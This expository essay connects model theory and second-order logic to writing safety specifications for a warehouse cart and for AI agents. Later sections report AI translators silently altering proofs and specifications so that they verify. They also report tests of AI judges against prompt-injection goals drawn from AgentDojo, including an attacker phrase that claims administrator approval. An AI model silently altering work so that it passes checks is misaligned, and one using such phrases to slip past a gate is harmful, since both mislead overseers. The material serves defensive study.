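Suppose we add the relation symbol Charger and the axiom Charger(a) ∧ ¬Charger(b), meaning that a has the charger and b doesn't. The formula Charger(x) then defines a.

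But we can also apply Padoa's method to the word "charger". In one structure, a names the north bay, and in another it names the south bay. In each, Charger is true only of the bay that a names. Both structures satisfy all the axioms and agree on Cart and Other, so those two relations don't define Charger. The designers could add that the charger is in the bay beside the gate, but then the same question arises about "gate". Since a specification contains finitely many symbols, these explanations eventually stop at a word that nothing else defines or come back to one already used.

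Some rules don't need the constant at all. The designers wanted to keep heavy loads out of a because the north bay has a weak floor. They could state that reason directly:

∀x (WeakFloor(x) → ¬Heavy(x)),

where Heavy(x) means that the cart is in bay x with a heavy load. Swapping the names a and b then makes no difference to the rule. It still depends on what WeakFloor stands for, but that is a fact about the floor that an engineer can measure.

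### Relabelling the whole domain

An automorphism must leave every relation and function unchanged. If the relations and functions may change along with the objects, any one-to-one rearrangement preserves the truth of every sentence. Button and Walsh (2015) call this the Push-Through Construction in *Structure and Categoricity*.

Start with any structure and any one-to-one matching h between its domain and another set, which may be the same set in a different order. Build a new structure on that set as follows:

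- If a constant named e, it now names h(e).
- If a relation was true of x and y, it is now true of h(x) and h(y), and of no other pairs. Relations with more or fewer arguments work in the same way.
- If a function gave the value z for x, it now gives h(z) for h(x).

By construction, h is an isomorphism, so exactly the same sentences are true in both structures.

For example, let h swap 0 and 1 and leave every other whole number in place. The symbol 0 now names the number one, and the symbol 1 names the number zero. The new addition applies h to each of two numbers, adds the results in the ordinary way, and applies h to the sum. In the sentence 1 + 1 = 2, both 1s now name zero. Applying h to each zero gives one, ordinary addition gives two, and h leaves two in place. The symbol 2 still names two, so the sentence is still true, as is every other true sentence of arithmetic.

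The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* gives a less mathematical example. Someone attaches three sprinters' names to the wrong runners and misunderstands which runners "is Jamaican" applies to. The mistakes cancel out, so each sentence about whether a named sprinter is Jamaican keeps its truth value. The entry also gives an interpretation in which the same names refer to the numbers 3, 4 and 5.

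This construction affects even symbols with explicit definitions. The formula Charger(x) fixes what the constant a names only relative to the word "charger", and a relabelling can change what both refer to together. The construction also applies to Asor's quoted constants. If we relabel the temporal rules as periodic sets of whole numbers, {G(near → slow)} can name the even numbers, and every equation that the gate checks keeps its truth value. The constant refers to the slow-down rule because the language's definition says how to read the text in the brackets, not because of any equation in the algebra.

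The structures that satisfy a categorical theory are all isomorphic, but they can contain different objects. Button and Walsh point out that a theory of arithmetic can pick out a class of isomorphic structures without picking out a particular object for "27" to name. Hilary Putnam used relabelling to raise the same question about what ordinary words refer to.

The bay axioms become categorical if the designers add Cart(a) and Other(b). Suppose a names the north bay, which holds the cart, and b names the south bay, which holds another vehicle. Swapping the bays in this structure gives a second structure, in which a names the south bay and Cart is true of the south bay alone. Every sentence of the specification is still true, but anyone who looks into the warehouse can see that "Cart" now applies to the bay with the other vehicle in it.

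## Strengthening the language and what that costs

No first-order axioms can exclude steps that come after all the ordinary ones, so a rule that the cart must "eventually" leave its bay always has an unintended reading. To exclude it, the designers need to write sentences about sets of steps as well as single steps. They can do this in second-order logic, where quantifiers can also apply to variables for sets and relations.

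### An axiom about every set

Write Sx for the number after x. The second-order induction axiom is

∀X (X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(Sy)) → ∀y X(y)).

In words, any set that contains 0, and contains Sy whenever it contains y, contains everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) explains that this axiom describes the natural numbers up to isomorphism when combined with two simpler ones: 0 is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors.

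First-order induction has a separate axiom for each formula, and in an unintended structure no formula is true of exactly the ordinary numbers. On the "full" reading of its set variables, the second-order axiom covers every set, whether or not a formula defines it. The pairs (q, z) satisfy Presburger arithmetic but break this axiom, because the ordinary numbers among them form a set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, but not (1, 0).

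Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that all structures satisfying the three axioms are isomorphic. Given two such structures, we can match their zeros, then the successors of the zeros, and so on. In each structure, the set of matched elements contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by induction it contains every element. The other two axioms ensure that no element gets two partners.

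The designers can now also write the rule about their warehouse map that no first-order theory could capture, that every place is reachable from every other:

∀X (∃x X(x) ∧ ∀x ∀y (X(x) ∧ Next(x, y) → X(y)) → ∀x X(x)).

If some place were unreachable from m, the set of places reachable from m would break this rule.

Second-order logic can even define addition from S. The sum of x and y is the number z such that every relation that pairs 0 with x, and pairs Su with Sv whenever it pairs u with v, also pairs y with z. Multiplication has a similar definition.

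### Why no proof system is complete

With axioms this precise, no proof system can derive everything that follows from them if a program can check its proofs. Suppose one could, and let A be any first-order sentence about adding and multiplying natural numbers. If A is true, it is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms, because these structures are all isomorphic. A therefore follows from the axioms and has a proof. If A is false, ¬A has a proof for the same reason. A program could then decide every such sentence by searching until it found a proof of A or of ¬A. But for any given program, one of these sentences states that it halts, so the search would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

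Kurt Gödel noticed the tension early. *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux* (Väänänen, 2026) quotes a passage from Gödel's doctoral thesis about the axioms for the real numbers. Given a complete proof system, a proof that those axioms leave some problem unsolvable would imply that two non-isomorphic structures satisfy them. But any two structures that satisfy them are provably isomorphic. Gödel left the passage out of the published version.

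The cart's designers would also lose a guarantee they had in first-order logic, that a search will eventually derive a contradiction from any two rules that conflict. In second-order logic on the full reading, two rules can be impossible to satisfy together even though no contradiction can be derived from them.

### Theories that are both categorical and decidable

A decidable theory can fix the form of its domain, even in first-order logic, because every finite structure with finitely many symbols has a single sentence that describes it up to isomorphism. The bay axioms with Cart(a) and Other(b) added are one such theory.

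Monadic second-order logic also provides an infinite example. It has variables for sets but not for relations between objects. The induction axiom needs only a set variable, so the language can state all three of Dedekind's axioms. On the full reading, these axioms fix the structure of the natural numbers. J. Richard Büchi proved in 1962 that the monadic theory of the natural numbers with the successor function S is decidable.

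His method turns formulas into automata. It represents each set of steps as an endless row of 0s and 1s, with a 1 at each step in the set. An automaton reads the rows column by column and accepts them if it can visit marked states infinitely often. Simple formulas have small automata. For "A or B", the new automaton runs either of the old ones. For "there is a set X", it can fill in the row for X with any 0s and 1s as it goes. The difficult case is "not", which requires an automaton that accepts exactly what the old one rejects. *The logical strength of Büchi's decidability theorem* (2016) examines which axioms are needed to prove that such an automaton always exists. Once a sentence has become an automaton, the sentence is true if the automaton can reach a loop that includes a marked state.

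This language can express more than linear temporal logic. For instance, no temporal formula can require exactly that the cart test its brakes at every even-numbered step. A monadic sentence can:

∃X (X(0) ∧ ∀t (X(St) ↔ ¬X(t)) ∧ ∀t (X(t) → Test(t))).

Büchi's method also detects the conflict between the three rules about Waiting, which were consistent with Presburger arithmetic although no ordinary run could satisfy them. But each "not" in a formula can make the automaton exponentially larger, and the worst-case running time is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the formula.

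Adding + makes the theory undecidable, because set variables and addition are enough to define multiplication. *Truncation in Differential Hahn Fields* (2018) does this in three steps:

- A number n divides k if k belongs to every set that contains 0 and contains x + n whenever it contains x.
- The product m(m + 1) is the number whose multiples are exactly the common multiples of m and m + 1.
- Other products follow from (m + k)(m + k + 1) = m(m + 1) + k(k + 1) + 2mk.

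So a theory can have either property, both or neither. The last row of the table is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual first-order theory of addition and multiplication, with one induction axiom for each formula.

| Theory | Fixes the form of its domain? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| All first-order truths about a finite structure | Yes | Yes |
| Monadic second-order theory of the numbers with S | Yes, on the full reading | Yes |
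| Monadic second-order theory of the numbers with addition | Yes, on the full reading | No |
| Presburger arithmetic | No | Yes |
| Peano arithmetic | No | No |

### A safety argument that confuses axioms with numbers

Gumbau Mezquita argues from the trade-off between descriptive power and complete proof systems that some safe AI systems cannot be proved safe. On this account, first-order logic has a complete proof system but is too weak to "contain PA" (Peano arithmetic), while second-order logic can describe the numbers but has no complete proof system. Any framework adequate for a general AI must contain PA, so Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to it.

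The conclusion holds for any consistent framework that includes PA and whose axioms a program can list. But the paper's argument mistakenly defines PA as the structure of the natural numbers, when PA is a first-order theory. First-order logic can't describe that structure up to isomorphism, but a first-order framework can still include PA. First-order set theory, for example, proves every axiom of PA.

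Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to first-order theories like Peano arithmetic (PA). Their proof system is complete, meaning that it can derive everything that follows from the axioms, but the axioms don't settle every sentence in the language. Designers who choose PA therefore get unprovable truths as well as unintended structures.

The undecidability of arithmetic comes from having addition and multiplication together. Gumbau Mezquita attributes self-reference to the "discrete nature" of the numbers, but Presburger arithmetic and Büchi's theory both describe discrete numbers and are decidable.

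### What "every set" means

The full reading assumes that "every set of steps" has a definite meaning. Logicians usually explain that meaning using set theory, but its standard axioms don't determine how many sets of natural numbers there are. The axioms can even leave open whether a monadic theory is decidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the monadic theory of ω₂, an ordered line far longer than the natural numbers.

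Leon Henkin proposed a different reading of second-order logic in 1950. A Henkin structure comes with its own collection of sets and relations, and the second-order variables range only over that collection. The collection must include every set and relation that a formula defines, but it may omit others. On this reading, second-order logic has a complete proof system, and the compactness theorem holds.

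The unintended numbers also return. Väänänen takes Dedekind's axioms and adds a constant c with the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ S0, c ≠ SS0 and so on. No structure satisfies all of these on the full reading, but some Henkin structure does. The Henkin structure's collection of sets omits the set of ordinary numbers, so the induction axiom never applies to that set.

The designers can't exclude such structures by adding an axiom that the collection contains every set. The natural attempt is

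∀X ∃Y ∀x (X(x) ↔ Y(x)),

but both X and Y range over the structure's own collection, so the sentence is true in every Henkin structure. The Stanford entry points out that no other second-order sentence works either.

Büchi's program would give the same answers if the only sets were those whose pattern eventually repeats, so it doesn't settle the matter. *The Borel monadic theory of order is decidable* (2024) gives a version of Saharon Shelah's proof that avoids automata. Given any sets of steps and a limit on the complexity of formulas, we can cut the number line into a first stretch and infinitely many later ones that no formula within that limit can distinguish. Replacing all the later stretches with copies of one of them gives sets that eventually repeat. So if any sets satisfy a formula, some eventually repeating sets do too.

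Compactness also gives a Henkin structure that contains unlimited steps and satisfies every sentence the program marks as true. The theory is categorical only under full semantics, where "every set" means every subset of the domain.

### Requiring addition to be computable

Stanley Tennenbaum found another way to exclude unintended numbers, using computability instead of sets. He proved that if we label the elements of a countable unintended structure for PA with ordinary numbers, no program can compute addition or multiplication from the labels.

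The proof for addition starts from two groups of programs, those that output 0 when run on their own text and those that output 1. No program that always halts can separate the two groups. If one could, another program could use it to predict its own output and then output the other value.

PA proves that for every m there is a number c such that, for each k below m, the k-th prime divides c exactly when program k outputs 0 within m steps. In an unintended structure, m can be larger than every ordinary number. The k-th prime then divides c for every program k in the first group and for none in the second.

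If a program could add elements of the structure, it could find the remainder when c is divided by the k-th prime. It would try quotients and remainders until the sum equaled c, and PA guarantees that this search ends. The program could therefore separate the two groups, which is impossible.

This method doesn't work for Presburger arithmetic, because a program can add the pairs (q, z). Undecidability alone doesn't make it work either. Robinson arithmetic, which has the rules for addition and multiplication but no induction axioms, is undecidable. According to *Weak Systems of Arithmetic* (Baez, 2011), it still has unintended structures in which a program can compute both operations.

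We also can't use computability to explain to a newcomer which numbers are the ordinary ones. A computation must end after finitely many steps, and someone who counts unlimited numbers of steps as finite will misunderstand that requirement too.

### Explaining numbers to an AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, discussed these questions in a series of posts in 2012 and 2013, partly to work out how an AI should reason about numbers. *Logical Pinpointing* is a dialogue with an imaginary logician who has never heard of numbers. The logician keeps finding unintended structures that fit the description, such as two numbers that are each the successor of the other. The other speaker adds axioms to exclude them, until the only unintended structures left are those with extra chains of numbers. The logician then suggests second-order induction. Yudkowsky concludes that axioms serve to establish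 that we are talking about numbers and not something else.

*Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* illustrates the induction axiom with an example. Suppose someone answers yes or no for each number, with yes for 0 and no for 42. If we ask about 41, 40 and so on, we will find a number that gets a yes while its successor gets a no. The axiom implies that nobody can avoid this, not even a superintelligence answering at random. The post also explains why unlimited numbers matter for reasoning about programs. A program that never halts may still halt at an unlimited step in some structure for PA, and if it does, PA can't prove that the program runs forever.

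Later in the series, Yudkowsky asks what an AI would do differently if it reasoned in second-order logic. One suggestion is that an AI that accepts second-order induction can expect a machine searching for a contradiction in PA to run forever, which PA can't prove. But an AI using first-order set theory would make the same prediction, because that theory proves that PA is consistent.

Another suggestion is that an AI could learn second-order induction as one short hypothesis instead of learning infinitely many first-order axioms. A commenter replied that the fair measure of a theory's complexity is the length of a program that recognises its axioms, and that program is short for first-order Peano arithmetic too.

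These replies seem right. An AI that interprets the second-order axioms and proof rules in Henkin's way will derive the same theorems as one that interprets them in the standard way. Yudkowsky concedes much of this, and suggests that taking second-order logic at face value may amount to believing in a true mathematical universe that no theory fully describes.

One of the economist Steven Landsburg's two main objections to the first post is that second-order logic isn't really logic, because computers can't check second-order proofs (Landsburg 2012, *Accounting for Numbers*). This is too strong, since Lean's language has variables for sets and properties, and its kernel checks every step of a proof. But no set of checkable rules derives every second-order consequence on the full reading.

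Landsburg's other, more serious objection is that Yudkowsky explains numbers by taking sets for granted, since the theorem that the axioms describe only one structure relies on set theory. He adds that the imaginary logician could not exist, because anyone who understands proofs understands sequences of steps and so already knows a lot about numbers.

Another reader defended the induction axiom as a way to settle disputes. Suppose you prove that 0 has some property and that if a number has it, so does the next. I object that your proof covers only the "small" numbers. If I accept induction for every property, I have to accept that all numbers have this one. We may not be able to say which sets exist, but if we agree on them, we must also agree on which numbers exist.

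### Internal categoricity

The philosopher Charles Parsons had proved a theorem based on a similar idea in 1990. Suppose the cart's designers count steps with their own zero and successor, 0 and S, and the company that runs the dispatcher uses 0′ and S′. If both accept second-order induction, then by Parsons's theorem some relation F matches the two number systems exactly. F pairs 0 with 0′, and whenever it pairs x with y, it also pairs Sx with S′y.

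The proof uses the relations that pair the two zeros and, whenever they pair two numbers, also pair their successors. F is the set of pairs that belong to all of these relations, and it exists because a formula defines it. Induction on the designers' numbers shows that each has exactly one partner, and induction on the dispatcher's numbers shows that each of those does too.

Button and Walsh call this result internal because it is a sentence of second-order logic that can be proved from the rules the designers already use. Dedekind's theorem is external because it is about structures and the sentences true in them. The internal proof needs no account of what the set variables range over, so it doesn't assume the full reading. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) presents the internal result as an answer to the worry that it is circular to justify belief in a single number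 structure by appealing to a far more complicated one. It adds that Väänänen has a version that uses only first-order logic.

The result is weaker than Dedekind's. Two number systems inside the same Henkin structure always match, but Väänänen notes that systems in different Henkin structures may not. According to *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2022), Button and Walsh accept that no internal theorem shows that axioms describe a single structure in the usual sense. They value a different consequence, which they call intolerance. For any sentence A about 0 and S, the rules prove that either A holds in every number system satisfying the axioms or ¬A does, though they may not prove which. So someone who accepts the rules can't consistently hold that A is true of one such system and false of another.

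The designers can't state Parsons's theorem in Büchi's decidable language, because F is a relation between numbers and that language has variables only for sets. Adding variables for relations would make the theory undecidable, since addition and multiplication would become definable. The designers could instead prove the theorem once in Lean and keep the decidable language for checking rules. The proof also requires the dispatcher's company to accept induction for properties stated in terms of the designers' numbers, because F is defined using both the designers' numbers and the company's.

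## Checking that the formula says what was meant

Designers can write the wrong rule in any language, however expressive. If they do, a program that settles every question about their formula will give correct answers about a rule they didn't want.

### Three slips

Suppose the cart tracks the objects around it, and the designers write

∀x (Person(x) ∧ Near(x) → Slow).

Suppose a rule limits a cart's speed around people, and its writers define a person as a tracked object that weighs between 40 and 150, meaning kilograms. But the tracking system records weights in grams and ignores anything under 5,000 grams. No tracked object counts as a person, so the rule is true however fast the cart drives. Logicians call such a rule vacuously true.

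Another slip is to put quantifiers in the wrong order. The sentence "one bay must always be free" has two readings:

∀t ∃x Free(x, t)

∃x ∀t Free(x, t)

The first formula lets the free bay change from one moment to the next, while the second requires one particular bay to stay free forever. If the designers want to keep a bay clear for fire crews but write the first formula, a crew may find the cart in the bay it expected to use.

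Functions cause a different kind of error. The designers might compute the cart's stopping distance as v²/(2a) and require it to be at most d. If the brakes have failed, a is 0 and the fraction has no value. But in first-order logic a function must have a value for every argument, so someone has to choose one. Lean defines division by zero as 0. A cart with failed brakes then has a stopping distance of 0 metres and satisfies the rule at any speed. Writing the rule without division, as v² ≤ 2ad, avoids this error, because when a is 0 only a stationary cart satisfies it.

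### Judging cases instead of symbols

These slips are easy to overlook in a formula but easy to recognise in an example, and a solver can produce the examples.

To test for vacuity, the designers ask the solver for a situation in which a person is near the cart. If their axioms include the 5,000-gram limit, the solver reports that none exists. To test the braking rule, they ask for a permitted situation in which the cart is going faster than 2 metres per second with less than a metre to stop. If the axioms limit a to values from 0 to 1, every answer has a = 0, which shows the problem with division.

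For the bay rule, they can compare two drafts in temporal logic:

G(free_a ∨ free_b)

G free_a ∨ G free_b

As with Cedar's policies, the solver looks for a case on which the two drafts disagree. It might return a run in which bay a is occupied only at step 0 and bay b only at step 1, which satisfies the first draft but not the second. The designers only have to decide whether that run is acceptable, without reading either formula, and their answer eliminates a draft. Because the language is decidable, the search always ends, so they also find out when two drafts are equivalent.

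Researchers use both techniques to grade AI translations. *LTLGuard* (2026) counts a temporal formula as correct if it is logically equivalent to the expected one, even if the two are written differently. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) presents a benchmark with example runs that satisfy or violate each English rule, so a program can test a formula against those runs.

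An equivalence check can pass vacuously. If two drafts are each self-contradictory, no run satisfies either, so the solver reports them as equivalent. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *claimcheck* when they rewrote contracts in Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications. They kept a rewritten contract only if the verifier could prove it equivalent to the original and could not prove its guarantee false.

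### What these checks miss

A formula can pass the basic tests and still be wrong. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) evaluates a system that translates English into temporal logic. The system's outputs were well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial 86.2% of the time, but equivalent to the intended formula only 27.8% of the time.

Comparing drafts doesn't detect a requirement that all of them leave out. Amster and colleagues give the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Two drafts with this omission may well be equivalent, in which case a solver will find no difference between them. Someone has to notice that the output should contain the same items as the input.

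The solver's examples also give only values for the symbols. If the designers forget the axiom about the 5,000-gram limit, the solver may return a "person" with a weight of 70, which looks right to anyone thinking in kilograms.

Drafts that use different atomic propositions are harder to compare. One draft might use "near" where another uses "within two metres", and nothing in the logic connects the two. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) therefore uses an AI judge rather than a formal equivalence test. Designers could instead agree on a shared vocabulary first.

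Some pipelines use solvers mainly to look for conflicts. In *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026), an AI model turns English driving goals into first-order rules. The design then checks whether they contradict existing rules and whether they preserve required safety properties. A rule with its quantifiers in the wrong order could pass both checks.

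### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models English requirements, each with a C program, and asked for formal specifications to check the programs against. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong, but the models weren't told this. A faithful specification should make the verifier reject a wrong program. For only about a quarter of the wrong programs, each model wrote a specification that was valid and that was classified as faithful in tests.

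Thirty-three of GPT-5.5's specifications let a wrong program pass. Six were too weak to detect the bug, and the other 27 followed the program's faulty behaviour instead of the requirement.

The figure of a quarter may be too low. The tests couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, often because they were complex, and Wang and colleagues counted these as failures. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

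The results for correct programs show why the verifier's approval is a poor measure of faithfulness. GPT-5.5's specifications passed 36.6% of the time when its prompt contained only the code, but 25.2% when the prompt also included the requirement. One requirement described a rhombus that grows by a layer of cells at each step. The model used this description to write a layer-by-layer definition, and the verifier couldn't prove that the definition matched the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1. With only the code, the model copied the formula into the specification, which passed immediately.

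Amster and colleagues built a benchmark that includes 182 Dafny contracts that the verifier accepts even though they don't match their English requirements. In one, the requirement is to remove the first element of an array, but the contract describes removing the last. Their tool has one AI model translate the contract back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare the two English texts. Averaged over matching and mismatched pairs, the tool was right 93.1% of the time on Dafny, compared with 84.0% for a single model that saw the requirement and the contract together. The cart's designers could read such a back-translation themselves.

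Newer models translate much more reliably, at least in mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested translations of 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted an AI agent's code for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real errors. One of the judges accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5. A closer review found translation errors in only 4 of the 54 cases counted as rejections for these two models.

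Even a good translator may repair a mistake that it should have preserved. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that the system misrepresented 2% of the correct steps and 18% of the incorrect ones. In a common case, a student multiplied matrices whose dimensions didn't fit. Lean rejected the step, so the system's AI model corrected it to get the code accepted. In the same way, a designer with a flawed rule could receive a formula for a different rule and never find out about the flaw.

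### Translating mathematics into Lean

In October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argued that no AI system can always translate mathematics into Lean faithfully. Their example starts from a list of polynomials with integer coefficients that a program can generate. A textbook picks the polynomial p from the list and defines m as the least whole number n for which

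p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in whole numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is trivial if m exists, but otherwise r has no value. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, for instance, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so m doesn't exist. Lean still accepts a translation that uses its standard function for the least element of a set of whole numbers. That function returns 0 for an empty set, so r becomes 1, which is the same mistake as in the stopping distance of a cart without brakes.

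Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for polynomials with nine or more unknowns besides n, no program can always determine whether m exists, even with an oracle that solves the halting problem. By a known theorem, for every machine M there is a polynomial p for which the equation has a solution exactly when M halts on input n. For this p, m exists exactly when M runs forever on some input. A program with the oracle could test the inputs one at a time, but the search would never end if M halts on all of them.

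Definitions with more alternating quantifiers lead to still harder problems. The paper summarises this by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem". An appendix makes the claim precise by ranking problems according to how many limits a program needs to solve them. The halting problem needs one, since a program can answer "no" until the machine halts and then change its answer to "yes". A translator that always returns either a faithful translation or a refusal would have to solve problems that need arbitrarily many limits.

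The theorem is correct, but it is about deciding whether a definition refers to anything, which human readers can't always do either. A translator could write "if such an m exists, then …", which requires no computation and is arguably more faithful to the textbook than a refusal. The difficulty also depends on the language. In Presburger arithmetic, a program can always determine whether some number satisfies a formula, so the designers can check that a phrase such as "the least number of crates" refers to something before they use it.

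The paper also shows that a verified Lean proof may differ from the written proof it came from. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with the polynomial wrongly factorised as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the corrected proof, which establishes the theorem but not the validity of the user's argument.

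Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate requires four extra derivatives in the paper but five in the Lean code. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem but note that it doesn't confirm every step of the written proof.

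Designers who require a Lean proof with every control program can accept any valid proof, as long as the theorem states the rule they meant. A mistranslated theorem is more serious, because proving it doesn't establish that rule. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. It reported success with 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, couldn't find one without a fatal error.

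### Whether anyone can fully specify harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can completely specify harm if its meaning comes from outside the specification. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, states the argument in terms of information theory. Let O be a random variable that records whether a situation is really harmful, and let S be the specification, which we can read as its verdict on that situation. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain O is. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes:

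I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S).

Here H(O | S) is the uncertainty about O that remains once we know the verdict. Young claims that if H(O) is greater than 0, then I(O; S) is less than H(O), so some uncertainty remains.

According to Young, this follows from the fact that harm is external to the specification and from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. But the inequality implies only that I(O; S) is at most H(O). The two are equal whenever the verdict determines O, which can happen even when O is external to the specification. Suppose O records whether anyone is within two metres of the cart. This depends on the warehouse and not on any text, yet a rule that applies "d ≤ 2" to the true distance d gets every case right. Young can exclude such a match for harm only by assuming that the specification leaves harm undetermined, which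 is the conclusion to be proved.

The conclusion does follow from a different assumption, that the same facts sometimes count as harm and sometimes don't, perhaps because careful judges disagree. In that case, no rule or person can predict every judgement from those facts alone.

Young also proposes I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of how well aligned a system is. This doesn't work, because the specification's verdict determines O whether it gets every case right or every case wrong, so the score is the same.

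A safety rule can be useful without matching harm exactly. Keeping the cart slow near people prevents injuries without defining "injury", though it causes some unnecessary delays. Young's own practical proposal is to build in physical limits on a robot's speed, force and reach that don't depend on its software, and it has a similar advantage.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) offers a definition of harm for use in specifications. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. The definition is precise, but someone has to supply the default and the value of each outcome. If the cart blocks a bay and a delivery arrives late, whether this counts as harm depends on whether the default is an on-time delivery.

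### The specification trap

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues more broadly that no fixed specification of values is enough for highly capable and autonomous AI systems. The argument combines three problems. Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure, so no single ranking of outcomes can represent them all. And a capable system changes the world in ways that alter what its rules mean. For example, an AI assistant may have to get its users' consent before it acts. If it builds such a strong rapport with them that they approve things they would once have refused, their consent no longer means what it did before.

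Spizzirri argues that the known remedies undermine each other. Collecting more data about people's choices helps only if those choices reflect consistent values, and the second problem is that they don't. A system can keep several objectives without ranking them, but it must still choose between them when it acts, and the data can't establish how it should choose.

Spizzirri acknowledges that the argument doesn't prove that every fixed specification must fail, and that fixed specifications are often adequate for tools with a bounded task and outside monitoring, such as the warehouse cart. Spizzirri's alternative is a system that continually revises its values and concepts through contact with people. But the system's values could drift away from theirs, someone could manipulate the process, and checking the system would be at least as hard as checking a fixed specification.

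The first two problems are less serious for prohibitions than for learned reward functions. Designers who forbid the cart from speeding near people state the norm directly instead of inferring it from behaviour, and they don't have to rank every possible outcome. A solver can find conflicts between rules, but the designers still have to settle them.

The third problem does affect prohibitions. Spizzirri doesn't think regular updates solve it, because the system still works towards a fixed target between updates. But the safety condition in Guarded Successor's gate is fixed on purpose. If the cart could revise that condition, the designers could no longer prove that it will always slow down near people.

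## Tying the terms to sensors, judges and models of the world

A proof that the cart obeys G(near → slow) takes the truth value of "near" as given. In the warehouse, a labelling function has to determine that value. This function might consist of a camera, a neural network that finds people in the image, and a cut-off distance of two metres.

Write "seen" for the signal this equipment sends when it detects someone nearby. A proof about the control program establishes only

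G(seen → slow).

To conclude that the cart slows down near people, the designers also need

G(near → seen).

No analysis of the control program can establish the second formula, because it depends on cameras, lighting and what people wear.

False alarms don't violate the slow-down rule, so the designers can make the detector oversensitive and accept some delays. But false alarms can lead the cart to break other rules, such as one that allows it to carry chemicals only while an attendant is near. A single detector can't be biased in the safe direction for both rules.

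### A payment cap and a fallible judge

Some terms are much easier to tie to the world than others. A program can check Ray's daily spending cap by adding up the payments. Another of Ray's policies forbids an AI assistant to email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Looking up the recipient is easy, but whether a message contains personal data depends on its meaning, so the gate has to rely on a judge, usually another AI model, which can be wrong.

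Ray tested 23 such judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on AI agents. Ninety-seven were ordinary requests from users, and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant in a document or web page for the agent to read. Each judge rated how likely each instruction was to violate a safety, privacy or similar policy. For a random pair of one user request and one attacker's goal, the probability that a judge rated the attacker's goal as riskier ranged from 66% to 86% across judges, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models weren't consistently better.

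These scores may understate what the judges can do. The judges saw only the instruction, without the conversation around it, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless out of context. In a smaller test on 60 complete tool calls, one of the same small models scored 98%. Another experiment used 123 pairs of cases with the same proposed action, differing only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted text. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised action as riskier in 116 pairs, while a model with half a billion gave equal ratings in all 123.

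A gate uses a threshold to turn ratings into decisions. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but blocks more harmless actions. Ray sets the threshold by conformal calibration, which takes the ratings of n known violations and uses the k-th lowest, where k is (n + 1) times the acceptable miss rate, rounded down. On average, the gate then misses new violations no more often than that rate, provided they resemble the known ones.

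This takes more examples than one might expect. Ray set thresholds using half of the data at a time, which left 17 or 18 violations. With so few, k rounds down to 0 for a target miss rate of 5%, so the only rule with a guarantee was to block everything, for all 23 judges. A target of 1% requires at least 99 recorded violations. With a target of 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

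### What a miss rate does to an enforceable rule

Ray's theorem about which policies a gate can enforce assumes predicates that are always correct. If a judge misses each violation with probability β, and its misses are independent, the probability that at least one of H violations gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

The table applies this formula to three of Ray's judges, with a fixed threshold and ten attempted violations. The last two columns show the results when the attacker adds a short phrase claiming that an administrator has approved the action.

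| Judge | Misses out of 35 | At least one of ten gets through | Misses with the added phrase | At least one of ten gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 70% | 7 | 89% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 93% | 28 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 97% | 5 | 79% |

The miss rate would have to be about 0.5% to keep the chance of any violation in ten attempts below 5%. Llama was the worst of the three at telling the two kinds of instruction apart, so its low miss rate isn't a sign of skill.

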